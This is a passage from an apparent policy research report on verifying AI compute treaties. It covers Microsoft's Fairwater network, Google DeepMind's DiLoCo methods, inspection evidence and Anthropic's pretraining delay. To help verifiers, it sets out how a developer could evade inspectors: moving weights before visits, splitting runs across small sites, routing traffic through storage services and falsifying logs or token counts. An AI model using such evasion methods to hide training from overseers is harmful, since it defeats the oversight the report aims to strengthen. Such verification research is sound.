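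Microsoft has described what the Fairwater network is for, but it did not mention a completed training run in its November 2025 announcements or its June 2026 one. Speirs spoke in the present tense of one job running across sites, but Russinovich said in the same announcement that nobody had "really run into that problem yet" of needing to train across regions, because nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale.

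The benefit of combining the sites is also currently modest. By Epoch AI's estimates, adding Wisconsin to a run in Atlanta would increase the computing power by 58 percent. When Wisconsin reaches its projected size in 2028, adding Atlanta at its current size would contribute only 17 percent. Atlanta alone could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A developer would need both sites only for a run at the limit of what is possible, or when other customers were using part of each. Still, Microsoft probably would not have paid for the AI WAN without expecting to use it, and a verifier should assume that runs across both sites are already possible.

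### Work that moves between sites

Microsoft intends to use Fairwater for more than pretraining, so that its expensive chips stay busy. Nadella told Patel that the company wanted to combine sites for a large training job and later use the same chips to generate data and serve customers. The chips would not be used "only for one workload forever". *Infinite scale* describes a system that dynamically assigns work among the connected sites. That work includes pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected body of data), reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data.

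A site might therefore be pretraining a model when inspectors arrive and answering customers' questions a week later, or the reverse, without anyone trying to deceive the inspectors. One site could also generate answers for reinforcement learning while another updates the model's weights, and generating those answers looks much like inference.

Several organizations share the network. Microsoft says it serves OpenAI, Microsoft's own model developers (the AI Superintelligence Team) and its AI assistant, Copilot. SiliconANGLE (2025) also lists the AI companies Mistral AI and xAI, but their use of the network is less certain. On the day of the announcement, GeekWire corrected its list of companies whose models would train there, and the corrected version includes only OpenAI and Microsoft.

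Sharing makes it harder to say whose run an inspector has found. Microsoft owns the chips, while OpenAI decides what runs on its share. Baker and colleagues define a cluster as chips under the control of a single entity, so a treaty that used this definition would have to specify which company controls the chips. If control meant ownership, OpenAI could split a run between Microsoft's chips and another supplier's, and neither owner's records would show the whole run.

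Because the sites are so large, inspecting only part of one provides weak evidence. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap in the earlier examples, needs about 5,800 H100 chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is less than 1 percent of the estimated computing power in Atlanta, so inspectors could confirm that 99 percent of the site was serving customers and still miss the run. If the whole site worked on it instead, the run would take about 18 hours, and Atlanta could complete nine such runs between weekly visits.

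Before a visit, a developer could also move a whole run elsewhere instead of withdrawing one site from a shared run. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and the optimizer's records might come to 14 terabytes. Using one percent of the AI WAN's stated capacity, the developer could send them from Atlanta to Wisconsin in about half a minute. Saving the data and restarting the software would probably take longer than the transfer. Training would then continue in Wisconsin while inspectors visited Atlanta. Inspecting both sites at once would prevent this move, but the AI WAN also connects older machines, and Microsoft plans to add more sites.

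The dedicated network gives a verifier an obvious place to measure traffic between sites, and a large, steady exchange of data there would be a reason to look closer. Light traffic would be only weak evidence that the sites were not training together. Synchronous training of the trillion-weight model would use only 0.4 percent of the stated capacity, so a link that seemed almost idle could be carrying all of its gradients. Power readings can also mislead, because Microsoft has software that adds extra work when activity falls, to keep the load on the grid steady. To establish what Atlanta contributed to training over a month, a verifier would need records for the whole month from Atlanta and from every site that could have exchanged weights or gradients with it.

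## Google DeepMind's test of loosely linked training across four regions

Google's Gemini runs and Microsoft's AI WAN both depend on very fast links, because synchronous training exchanges a full gradient at every step. Google DeepMind has developed a method that needs far less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). The AI WAN's stated capacity is roughly 100,000 times as large. The method builds on two earlier versions, DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo.

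### DiLoCo: one exchange after hundreds of steps

DiLoCo is short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divided the chips into groups, now usually called learners. Each learner has a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All learners start with the same weights.
2. Each learner trains alone for about 500 steps. Its chips exchange gradients with each other but not with other learners.
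3. Each learner subtracts its final weights from its starting weights, which gives its net change over the round.
4. The learners average their net changes and use the result to update the shared weights. The next round starts from there.

A net change is the same size as a single gradient, however many steps it covers, so the learners send about 500 times less data than in synchronous training.

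Step 4 is called the outer update. It treats the average net change as if it were a gradient:

Δ = average over all learners of (*θ* − *θₘ*)

new *v* = 0.9 × *v* + Δ

new *θ* = *θ* − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new *v*)

Here *θ* is the shared weights at the start of the round, *θₘ* is the weights of learner *m* at the end, and *v* is a running record of earlier changes that starts at zero. The formula is a common form of Nesterov momentum, a rule that takes larger steps when successive rounds change the weights in the same direction. The values 0.7 and 0.9 come from the 2023 experiments.

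Suppose that a model has a single weight, which starts at 10, and that two learners train it. After 500 steps, learner A has moved it to 8.8 and learner B to 9.2. Their net changes are 1.2 and 0.8, so Δ is 1.0 and *v* becomes 1.0. The new shared weight is

10 − 0.7 × (1.0 + 0.9 × 1.0) = 8.67

Both learners now start from 8.67. If A ends the second round at 8.07 and B at 8.27, Δ is 0.5 and *v* becomes 1.4. The shared weight falls by 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 1.4), or about 1.23, to 7.44. Both learners lowered the weight in both rounds, so the outer update lowered it further than either learner had.

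In the main 2023 DiLoCo experiment, eight learners trained a model with 150 million weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from synchronous training with the same data and computation. A third model reached 14.72 by using the same amount of computation for eight times as many updates in sequence, but it took eight times as long to train. DiLoCo therefore saves time and network traffic but uses computation less efficiently than training in sequence.

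The method also tolerated a lot of disruption. When Douillard and colleagues randomly blocked half of the learners' contributions, perplexity rose by only 2.1 percent. They also changed the number of learners during training and found that the model's quality depended on the total amount of computation and little on when it took place. But their largest model had only 400 million weights.

### Streaming DiLoCo: one fragment at a time

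DiLoCo exchanges data rarely, but it still sends the whole model at once, and the learners have to wait for the transfer. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues split the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged them at different times. With two fragments, each exchanged every 100 steps, the learners might exchange the first at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250.

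The learners keep training while a fragment is being sent, then blend the merged version into their own copy. They also send each number in 4 bits instead of 32, but add up the received numbers at full precision.

In one comparison, two learners trained a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens. They exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 terabytes for conventional data parallelism, and the two methods produced about equally good models. Over a 1 Gbps link, the estimated training time was 8.75 hours instead of 1,097. The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion weights. A model with 100 billion weights was only simulated, and in that simulation links of 1 to 5 Gbps were enough to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time.

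The fragments may also keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlapped sending without fragments on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: learners that never wait

The learners in Streaming DiLoCo still move in lockstep, so a broken machine in one of them can hold up all the others. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this dependence by adding a central program, the syncer, which merges whatever has arrived:

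1. Each learner trains at its own speed. After every step, it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, usually just one. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others.
3. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, gives each version a weighting and applies the outer update.
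4. It sends the new fragment to all connected learners. They replace their own version and carry on training.

A learner's weighting is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. In the example with one weight, suppose A and B process the same number of tokens per step, but B is slower and has completed only a third as many steps. A's result then counts three times as much as B's. With the same net changes as before, Δ is (3 × 1.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 1.1, and the first round ends at 8.54 instead of 8.67. If B's site has lost power, B's weighting is zero, Δ is 1.2, and the round ends at 8.40. A doesn't have to wait for B in either case.

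For most of the model, the syncer averages the length and the direction of the learners' net changes separately, which preserves the length. In a model with billions of weights, these changes are almost at right angles to each other, so a plain average of eight would be only about a third as long as each one. When both learners move a single weight the same way, the two methods give the same result.

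### What the tests found

The main results come from several different tests, some of them simulations:

| Measure | Decoupled DiLoCo | Conventional training | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed across four regions | More than 20 times faster | Baseline | Real run, 12 billion weights |
| Bandwidth across eight data centers | 0.84 Gbps | 198 Gbps | Simulation, 5 billion weights |
| Average benchmark score | 64.1 | 64.4 | Real training of Gemma 4 models |
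| Useful running time with 1.2 million chips | 88% | 58% if the run can drop failed chips, 27% if it cannot | Simulated failures |

The 12-billion-weight run had three learners in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. It ran at about the same speed as a run with all eight in one data center, because each exchange took no longer than a single training step. This is good evidence that the method works over long distances and slow links.

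The twentyfold speedup is less informative. The conventional run had to use the same slow links, without upgrades, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". A company planning a large synchronous run would install more network capacity, as Google did for Gemini. The published results for this run also cover speed but not the quality of the model.

The evidence on quality comes from other models. The averages of 64.1 and 64.4 closely match the team's detailed results for a model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens and tested on seven text and seven image benchmarks. Scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to several points, with each training method ahead on some, so the 0.3-point gap between the averages probably means little. The largest model in the quality comparison had 9 billion weights. It scored 68.0 on text, compared with 67.8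 for conventional training, and 55.3 on images, compared with 56.2.

For the failure test, the team assumed that each chip would fail once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that is one failure every 26 seconds. The team simulated when failures would occur among 1.2 million chips, then trained real models on far fewer chips, removing parts of the run according to that schedule.

Douillard's announcement compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88 percent with 27 percent, the figure for training that has to stop whenever a chip fails. The fairer comparison is with 58 percent, the figure for synchronous training that can drop failed chips, which Google could already do when it trained Gemini 2.5. The advantage is also smaller with fewer chips. With 150,000, the figures are 98 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88 percent for synchronous training that can drop failed chips.

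### Where the bandwidth saving comes from

The bandwidth simulation uses a model with 5 billion weights and steps of one second. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 80 gigabits. When eight data centers combine their gradients in a ring, each sends 1.75 times that amount, or 140 gigabits, at every step. Conventional training can send most of this during the backward pass, so each data center has about 0.7 seconds to send its data if the chips are to spend 95 percent of their time calculating. Sending 140 gigabits in that time requires the 198 Gbps.

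Decoupled DiLoCo reduces this in several ways:

- **Fewer exchanges.** The team split the model into 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps. The average falls from 140 gigabits per step to 5.8.
- **Fragments.** They spread the traffic evenly. Without them, the link would be empty for 23 steps and then have to carry 140 gigabits at once.
- **Smaller numbers.** Using 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the 5.8 gigabits to about 1.5.
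- **Overlapped sending.** This does not reduce the amount of data, but each fragment has up to two steps to arrive while the chips continue to calculate.

The team's own figures are even lower, at 3.3 Gbps with 16-bit numbers and 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit numbers. This may be because the simulation gives each fragment two steps to cross the link without allowing for the other fragment crossing at the same time. Even at 1.5 Gbps, the method would need less than 1% of the bandwidth that conventional training needs.

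Longer steps reduce the required bandwidth further. In simulations with five-second steps, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.17 Gbps and conventional training needs 40 Gbps. Using fewer bits per number works only up to a point. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, 4-bit numbers raised the prediction error by 0.09 percent, but 2-bit numbers raised it by 32 percent.

### Consequences for verification

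Google DeepMind tested the method's speed and reliability, not whether it could hide a training run. The consequences for verification are inferences from the method's design, and they assume that it would also work for much larger models.

The traffic between sites could be very light. In the earlier example of a model with a trillion weights and ten-second steps, each of two sites had to send 1.6 terabits per second. With Decoupled DiLoCo's settings, this falls to about 17 gigabits per second, or 0.004 percent of the AI WAN's stated capacity. Whether a cap on network traffic would catch such a run depends on where the cap applies and how low it is. The sites would also no longer pause for each other, so an inspector couldn't detect the run from the delays that spread through a synchronous one.

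Each site could be small. If the 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier examples were split among eight learners, the number Google DeepMind tested most, each site would need 725 H100 chips. Those chips would have enough memory for a model with a trillion weights, but the site would draw less than a megawatt, too little for satellites to find it reliably. A synchronous run could use the same eight sites but would need much faster links between them.

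As in a synchronous run, closing one site would not stop the training. Here the other learners would not have to reorganize, because the syncer would merge fewer contributions. To end the training, a verifier would have to find and stop nearly all the learners and secure every saved copy of the weights.

Sites could also join for part of the run. The team kept four learners running throughout and added up to twelve more for half of the computation. Adding all twelve shortened the run by 38 percent compared with using four learners alone, and the model was about as good. A developer could use the same approach to train at whichever sites were not expecting inspectors.

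But rejoining a large model's training run would be conspicuous. For the model with a trillion weights, a returning learner must fetch about 14 terabytes from another learner. In the published design, the transfer must finish within 24 steps, or the rest of the run has to wait. With ten-second steps, that requires about 470 Gbps, nearly 30 times the normal traffic. Over a 17 Gbps link, the transfer would take almost two hours. A developer could change the design to allow a slower transfer or bring the data in on storage drives, but a verifier who monitored the link would be more likely to notice a site that came and went than one that trained continuously.

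Different learners can use different chips. The team combined two generations of Google's TPUs, with the slowest learner 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added more variation in speed. The chips stayed busy 100 percent of the time when the syncer didn't wait for every learner, compared with 84 percent when it did, and the benchmark results were similar. A register that covered only the newest chips could therefore miss part of a run, and an inspector could not assume that all sites contribute equally.

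The syncer runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips, so an inspection that covered only AI chips would miss it. Google DeepMind's design divides the syncer into one part per learner, and these parts could be at different sites.

The syncer could be very useful to inspectors if they did find it, because it receives step and token counts from every learner. The team's version can also keep a log detailed enough to repeat the entire run exactly. An accurate log would show how many learners took part and how much text they processed. Inspectors could use those figures and the model's size to estimate the size of the run. But the developer could turn off or falsify the log.

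Low-communication training might also share chips with inference. In *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 135 million weights on an eight-chip machine that was also answering requests. Merging took about eight seconds and delayed some answers. When the software merged during predicted quiet periods, the share of late answers fell from 6.5 to 5.1 percent. A test on such a small model is weak evidence about large runs, but finding that a group of chips serves real customers would not rule out training on the same chips.

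### How close the method is to frontier training

Google DeepMind's test models are much smaller than frontier models. The largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew of in 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 2 trillion weights, about 170 times as many as the 12-billion-weight test model. The gap in computation is larger. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the test with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 run used about 1,300 times as much.

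Other developers have published larger low-communication runs:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The most important of these is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained over ordinary internet connections (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could take part. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, in which they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for about 70 seconds.

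Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, in 2-bit form, and saved the rest for later rounds. This reduced the data by a factor of 146, to about 2 gigabytes per participant per round. The participants exchanged their changes through a commercial cloud storage service instead of connecting to each other directly. An inspector at one of these sites would have seen traffic to a storage provider, not to another data center.

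Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. It scored worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Because Llama 2 dates from 2023, the result shows that the method can produce a competent large model, but not that it can produce a leading one. The run would have to be about 40 times larger to reach a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

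Orion-100B has more weights but is much weaker evidence. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a two-day test on 48 older chips in five US data centers. The company Macrocosmos stopped the test because of the cost. Each chip held only one-sixteenth of the model, and the system trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place. The test suggests that a low-communication run doesn't need a full copy of the model at every site, but the model was trained on far too little text to be useful.

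Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported an earlier experiment that used a variant called DiLoCoX to train a model with 107 billion weights. The company 0G, which presents DiLoCoX as its own, describes it as a demonstration of a training framework, whereas anyone can download and use Covenant-72B.

It is less clear how much quality the method loses as runs grow. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that communicating less makes the merged updates worse. Epoch AI estimates from an earlier Google study that going from one learner to eight is like losing a third of the computation. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 learners would need six times as much computation as a conventional run.

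Google DeepMind's newer results for loosely linked training are better. A model with 2 billion weights trained this way did slightly worse on text than a conventionally trained one after 26 billion tokens, but slightly better after 1.3 trillion. Results were a little worse with 16 learners than with eight. A violator could probably accept the loss in model quality from using a handful of sites, but hiding a run across thousands of very small ones would cause a much larger loss.

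No developer appears to have said it trains a frontier model this way. Douillard calls the method practical for "production-level" pretraining, but also describes tightly synchronized training as "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models" and says Google is exploring alternatives.

Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. For everyone else, it expects finding enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. The largest decentralized runs it knew of in December 2025 used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier runs. Their computation was growing about 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. That forecast is about volunteers and small companies. A large developer or a government that broke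 an agreement would already have the chips and might accept a less efficient method.

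## What an inspector at one site could conclude

Suppose that a developer has 50,000 chips at each of four sites and uses all of them for one training run. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and the run lasts 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. The size of the run is

200,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

Each site contributes a quarter of this, about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that the developer's government has agreed to a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The whole run uses about twice the limit, so the developer has broken it if it applies to each run, but if it applies to each site, all four sites comply because each uses only just over half of its allowance.

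### Counting by site or by run

The United States briefly had a rule that counted computing power by site. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, a reportable cluster had to be able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and have a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The cluster also had to be in a single data center.

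The order's definition used a cluster's theoretical peak speed. If the chips in the example run at 40 percent of their peak, each site has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The developer would have had to report all four sites, but as separate clusters, and nothing in the definition would have connected them. If the developer had spread the same chips over six sites, each would have had a peak speed of about 8.3 × 10¹⁹, and the developer would not have had to report any of them.

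Besides its rule on clusters, the order required developers to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. The example run is ten times that size, so an honest developer would have reported it. But a government checking the developer's figure against the list of clusters could not have told which clusters had worked together.

The European Union and California apply their compute thresholds to each model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Both laws count all the computation that went into a model, so splitting the work across sites doesn't change whether it crosses the threshold. A developer may cross either threshold but then has further obligations, such as reporting serious incidents.

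Counting computation by model closes the loophole in the definition, but someone still has to check the count. Ansari points out that the EU and US rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them. If the developer in the example reported 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of the full 10²⁷, an inspector who measured the computation at one site would get the same figure as the false report.

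A verifier could try setting a lower limit for each site. With the half-threshold margin that Baker and colleagues suggest, that limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each of the four sites would narrowly exceed it. If the developer added a fifth site, each would contribute about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fall below the limit. The developer can keep adding sites, so the verifier would have to keep lowering the limit until the limit also ruled out a lot of legitimate work.

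### What the evidence supports

An inspector might want to show that training is under way at a site, that the site takes no part in training, or that no forbidden run is under way anywhere. Nothing inside one site can establish the last of these. For the other two, the evidence varies in strength:

| Evidence | Can it show training at the site? | Can it rule out training at the site? | Effect of low-communication training |
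|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Only if the site is not operating | Small sites that satellites miss become more useful |
| Power draw and swings | It can suggest it | Only if the draw is very low | Swings at different sites no longer coincide |
| Workload classification | It can suggest it | Weakly | Each site looks like a separate, smaller run |
| Job records | Yes, if genuine | Only if complete | Records may cover just one site |
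| Stored weights and optimizer state | Yes, though it may be over | Weakly, because operators can delete them | Token counts may cover just one site |
| Outgoing traffic | Yes, if heavy and regular | No | Traffic falls to about 1 percent |

Satellite images are best for finding sites and estimating their size. According to Wasil and colleagues, commercial satellites can make out details smaller than a meter, including specialized cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the chips' heat. If the chips in the example draw as much power as those in Microsoft's Fairwater racks, each site needs about 97 megawatts. That is roughly ten times the size at which satellites begin to miss data centers, so a verifier would probably find all four sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) shows that Epoch AI's public catalog already covers 96 of the largest AI sites, 76 of them in operation.

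The verifier could use a site's size and chip type to estimate how long the site would take to reach the limit alone, which is about 116 days in the example. If the developer has only one site, the verifier then knows that a forbidden run can't have finished in 60 days. If the developer has four, the estimate is useful only if the verifier knows which of them work together, and the fiber between them is usually underground. Wasil and colleagues also expect violators to put data centers underground or to pump their heat into a large body of water.

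Electricity readings add some information about how hard the chips are working. Wasil and colleagues think a verifier could convert a data center's energy use into a reasonable estimate of its computation, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Over 60 days, each site in the example would use about 140 gigawatt-hours, but the verifier would not know what share of their peak speed the chips achieved. At the usual 20 to 60 percent, the estimates range from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all below the limit.

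A high, steady power draw fits training but also fits other work. Ansari gives climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling as examples, and notes that no published study has measured how often power readings wrongly suggest training. At a site full of AI chips, a more likely explanation is heavy demand from customers.

Rapid swings in power could be more revealing. Because the chips in a synchronous run work in lockstep, a site's power draw tends to rise and fall with each training step, and four sites that shared a run would have the same rhythm. A verifier with second-by-second readings from all four might link them without entering any of them. This is an inference from how the training works, and load-smoothing software such as Microsoft's could hide the pattern. In low-communication training, the chips inside each site still work in step, so each site's power still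 swings, but the swings need not match across sites.

Workload classification combines several such signals. Software estimates what kind of job is running from metadata such as its power use, network traffic and memory activity, without reading the customer's code or data. Ansari cites 95 percent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of model, but that result came from a cooperative setting. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their training, and the classifiers are less accurate when a developer spreads the training over several providers.

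Even a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would leave an inspector with a lot to check. Suppose a site runs 1,000 jobs in a week, ten of which are training, and the classifier is equally accurate on training and other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 of the others, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. This is acceptable if the inspector can examine every flagged job. A result with no flags is less reassuring, because a developer could have tested a disguise against the same software beforehand. Running the classifier at all four sites would not help much, since a disguise that worked at one would probably work at the others.

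Job records are more direct evidence. Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, mostly for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable by verifiers today, but each provider's records cover only its own chips. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches some fraction of a regulatory threshold. If the four sites in the example belonged to four providers, and each set its warning at half the limit, all four warnings would come on day 58 of the 60-day run.

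An inspector may learn more about the whole run from the developer's records. In ordinary synchronous training, the software usually gives every process the total number of processes. An inspector at one site might therefore find a settings file for a 200,000-chip job in a building with 50,000 chips. With low-communication training, the equivalent file could list only the 50,000 local chips, and the job would look like a complete run of permitted size. The code for the outer update, which merges the site's results with those from other sites, would then be the sign of a larger run.

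The optimizer state is another direct source of evidence. It consists mainly of running averages of past gradients, which the optimizer usually keeps for every weight. A site that only serves customers has no use for these averages. If an inspector finds them in the chips' memory and sees them change, training is under way. If they are only in storage, they could be left over from an earlier run or backed up from a run at another site.

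A saved copy of a run often includes a count of the tokens processed so far, and that count can reveal the size of the whole run. If the model in the example has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token, the run processes about 173 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² weights × 1.73 × 10¹⁴ tokens ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

In a synchronous run, each site may well store the full token count, because all the copies of the model are at the same point in the data. An inspector at any of the four sites could then calculate that the run was over the limit. In a low-communication run, each site might store only its own count of 43 trillion tokens, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either way, the operator could change this single number, so an inspector would want to compare it with other records.

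Of all the evidence at a site, outgoing traffic varies most with the training method. With a trillion weights and ten-second steps, each of the four sites might send 2.4 terabits per second in a synchronous run, but only about 25 gigabits per second with Decoupled DiLoCo's settings. The inspector could use the traffic's destination to find the other sites, unless the traffic goes through a storage service.

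The low-communication version of the example is therefore much harder for an inspector than the synchronous one. A developer could hand over genuine power readings, job records and stored weights from one site, all consistent with a lawful run of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspector would correctly conclude that the site was training a model and had stayed below the limit. To suspect anything more, the inspector would have to notice that the weights sometimes changed in ways the site's own training didn't explain.

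### Data generation, idle periods and shared sites

One of the four sites might only generate answers for reinforcement learning at the other three. A workload classifier could easily mistake this for serving customers, and an inspector who looked for gradients or optimizer state would find none. How the other three sites combined their updates would make little difference, because the fourth would not take part.

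The best clue would probably be how often the weights change. A company that serves customers may keep the same model for weeks, whereas a site that supports reinforcement learning needs fresh weights regularly. If the site received a new copy of a trillion-weight model every ten minutes, the average incoming flow would be about 27 gigabits per second. The inspector could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start of the visit and again a few hours later. If it had changed, the operator would need a good explanation. The inspector could also ask where the model's questions came from. Customers send questions at all hours and on many subjects, while a training program typically sends large batches of problems whose answers software can score. A developer could weaken both clues by updating the weights less often or by mixing in questions from real customers.

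The rules also have to specify whether the site's work counts toward the total. The EU's AI Act counts the computation used to create artificial training data, and California counts reinforcement learning. If the agreement in the example counted only the chips that update the weights, the run would total 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with one generating site, still over the limit, and 5.2 × 10²⁶ with two, just over it. With three, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁶, and the developer could use all 200,000 chips for 60 days without breaking the agreement.

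An inspector may also arrive when a site is between jobs and have to rely on what remains, such as saved weights, power records and logs. The operator would have had time to remove some of this evidence. Empty storage would not prove anything, since developers routinely delete old copies to free up space. The utility's electricity records are harder to remove, but they can only show that the chips were busy.

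Surprise visits would help only if they were frequent. Suppose inspectors visit each of the four sites once a year on a random day. Each visit would have a 16 percent chance of falling within the 60-day run, and the chance that at least one of the four would do so is 51 percent. Even then, the inspectors might see only a permitted amount of training. Monthly visits to every site would guarantee that inspectors saw each one during the run, provided the developer did not withdraw a site from the run when they arrived.

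Sharing a site can create the opposite problem by making lawful training look like a violation. Suppose two unrelated developers each use 50,000 chips in the same building, and each trains its own model with 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither exceeds the limit, but their combined total of 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP does. A verifier who counted compute by site would raise a false alarm here and would also miss the run split across four sites.

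To avoid that mistake, the inspector has to assign every job to the right developer. The provider's customer list helps, but one developer could rent chips through several companies. Ansari discusses rules that would make cloud providers verify who ultimately owns a customer, as banks have to. He also notes that a customer can divide its work among providers or countries, so these checks would need coordination between providers. A developer that agrees to an inspection can let the inspector examine its own jobs, but probably not those of other customers. The inspector might then learn a lot about one customer's chips and almost nothing about the rest of the building.

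### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

A recent announcement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how little a site visit might settle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

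The delay covers only the pretraining of one model, not all of Anthropic's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) explains. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

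Some readers asked whether the delay was real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to their later training. In that case, the chips would have been busy with other work. Another commenter replied that a false announcement would be so serious that someone inside would reveal it.

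When Anthropic earlier raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, it said there would have to be a credible way to show that the leading companies had really slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

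A verifier would first have to find out where Anthropic's computing takes place. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the company's stock market filing, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion worth of computing from SpaceX through 2029. Fluidstack is building data centers specifically for Anthropic in Texas and New York, which Anthropic (2025) expected to open during 2026. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes further US data centers that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and Anthropic will rent.

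Public sources do not list every site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had contracted for about 15 gigawatts of computing by October 2026, but only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of it was for specific sites. That leaves at least 5.4 gigawatts without a known location, while the four sites in the example would need about 0.4 gigawatts in total. Much of the contracted capacity is for future years, so the amount Anthropic could be using at unknown locations today is surely much smaller, though a verifier starting from public sources would not know by how much.

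Suppose an inspector visited the Fluidstack site in Texas in December, and it was already open. The site is for Anthropic alone, so the inspector would not have to separate Anthropic's jobs from those of other customers, as they would at an Amazon or Google site. With full access, the inspector could find out what the chips were doing that day. If most of them were pretraining one very large new model, that would be strong evidence against the announcement.

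Finding some training at the site would be consistent with the delay Anthropic announced. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it spent on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If that pattern continues through the delay, an inspector should expect to find chips exchanging gradients, stored optimizer state and perhaps small pretraining experiments. The paragraph about the delay gives no limit in chips or FLOP, so the inspector would have to judge when an experiment had become large enough to count as the next model. A single job running on tens of thousands of chips for several weeks would be hard to describe as smaller-scale research, but many cases would be less clear.

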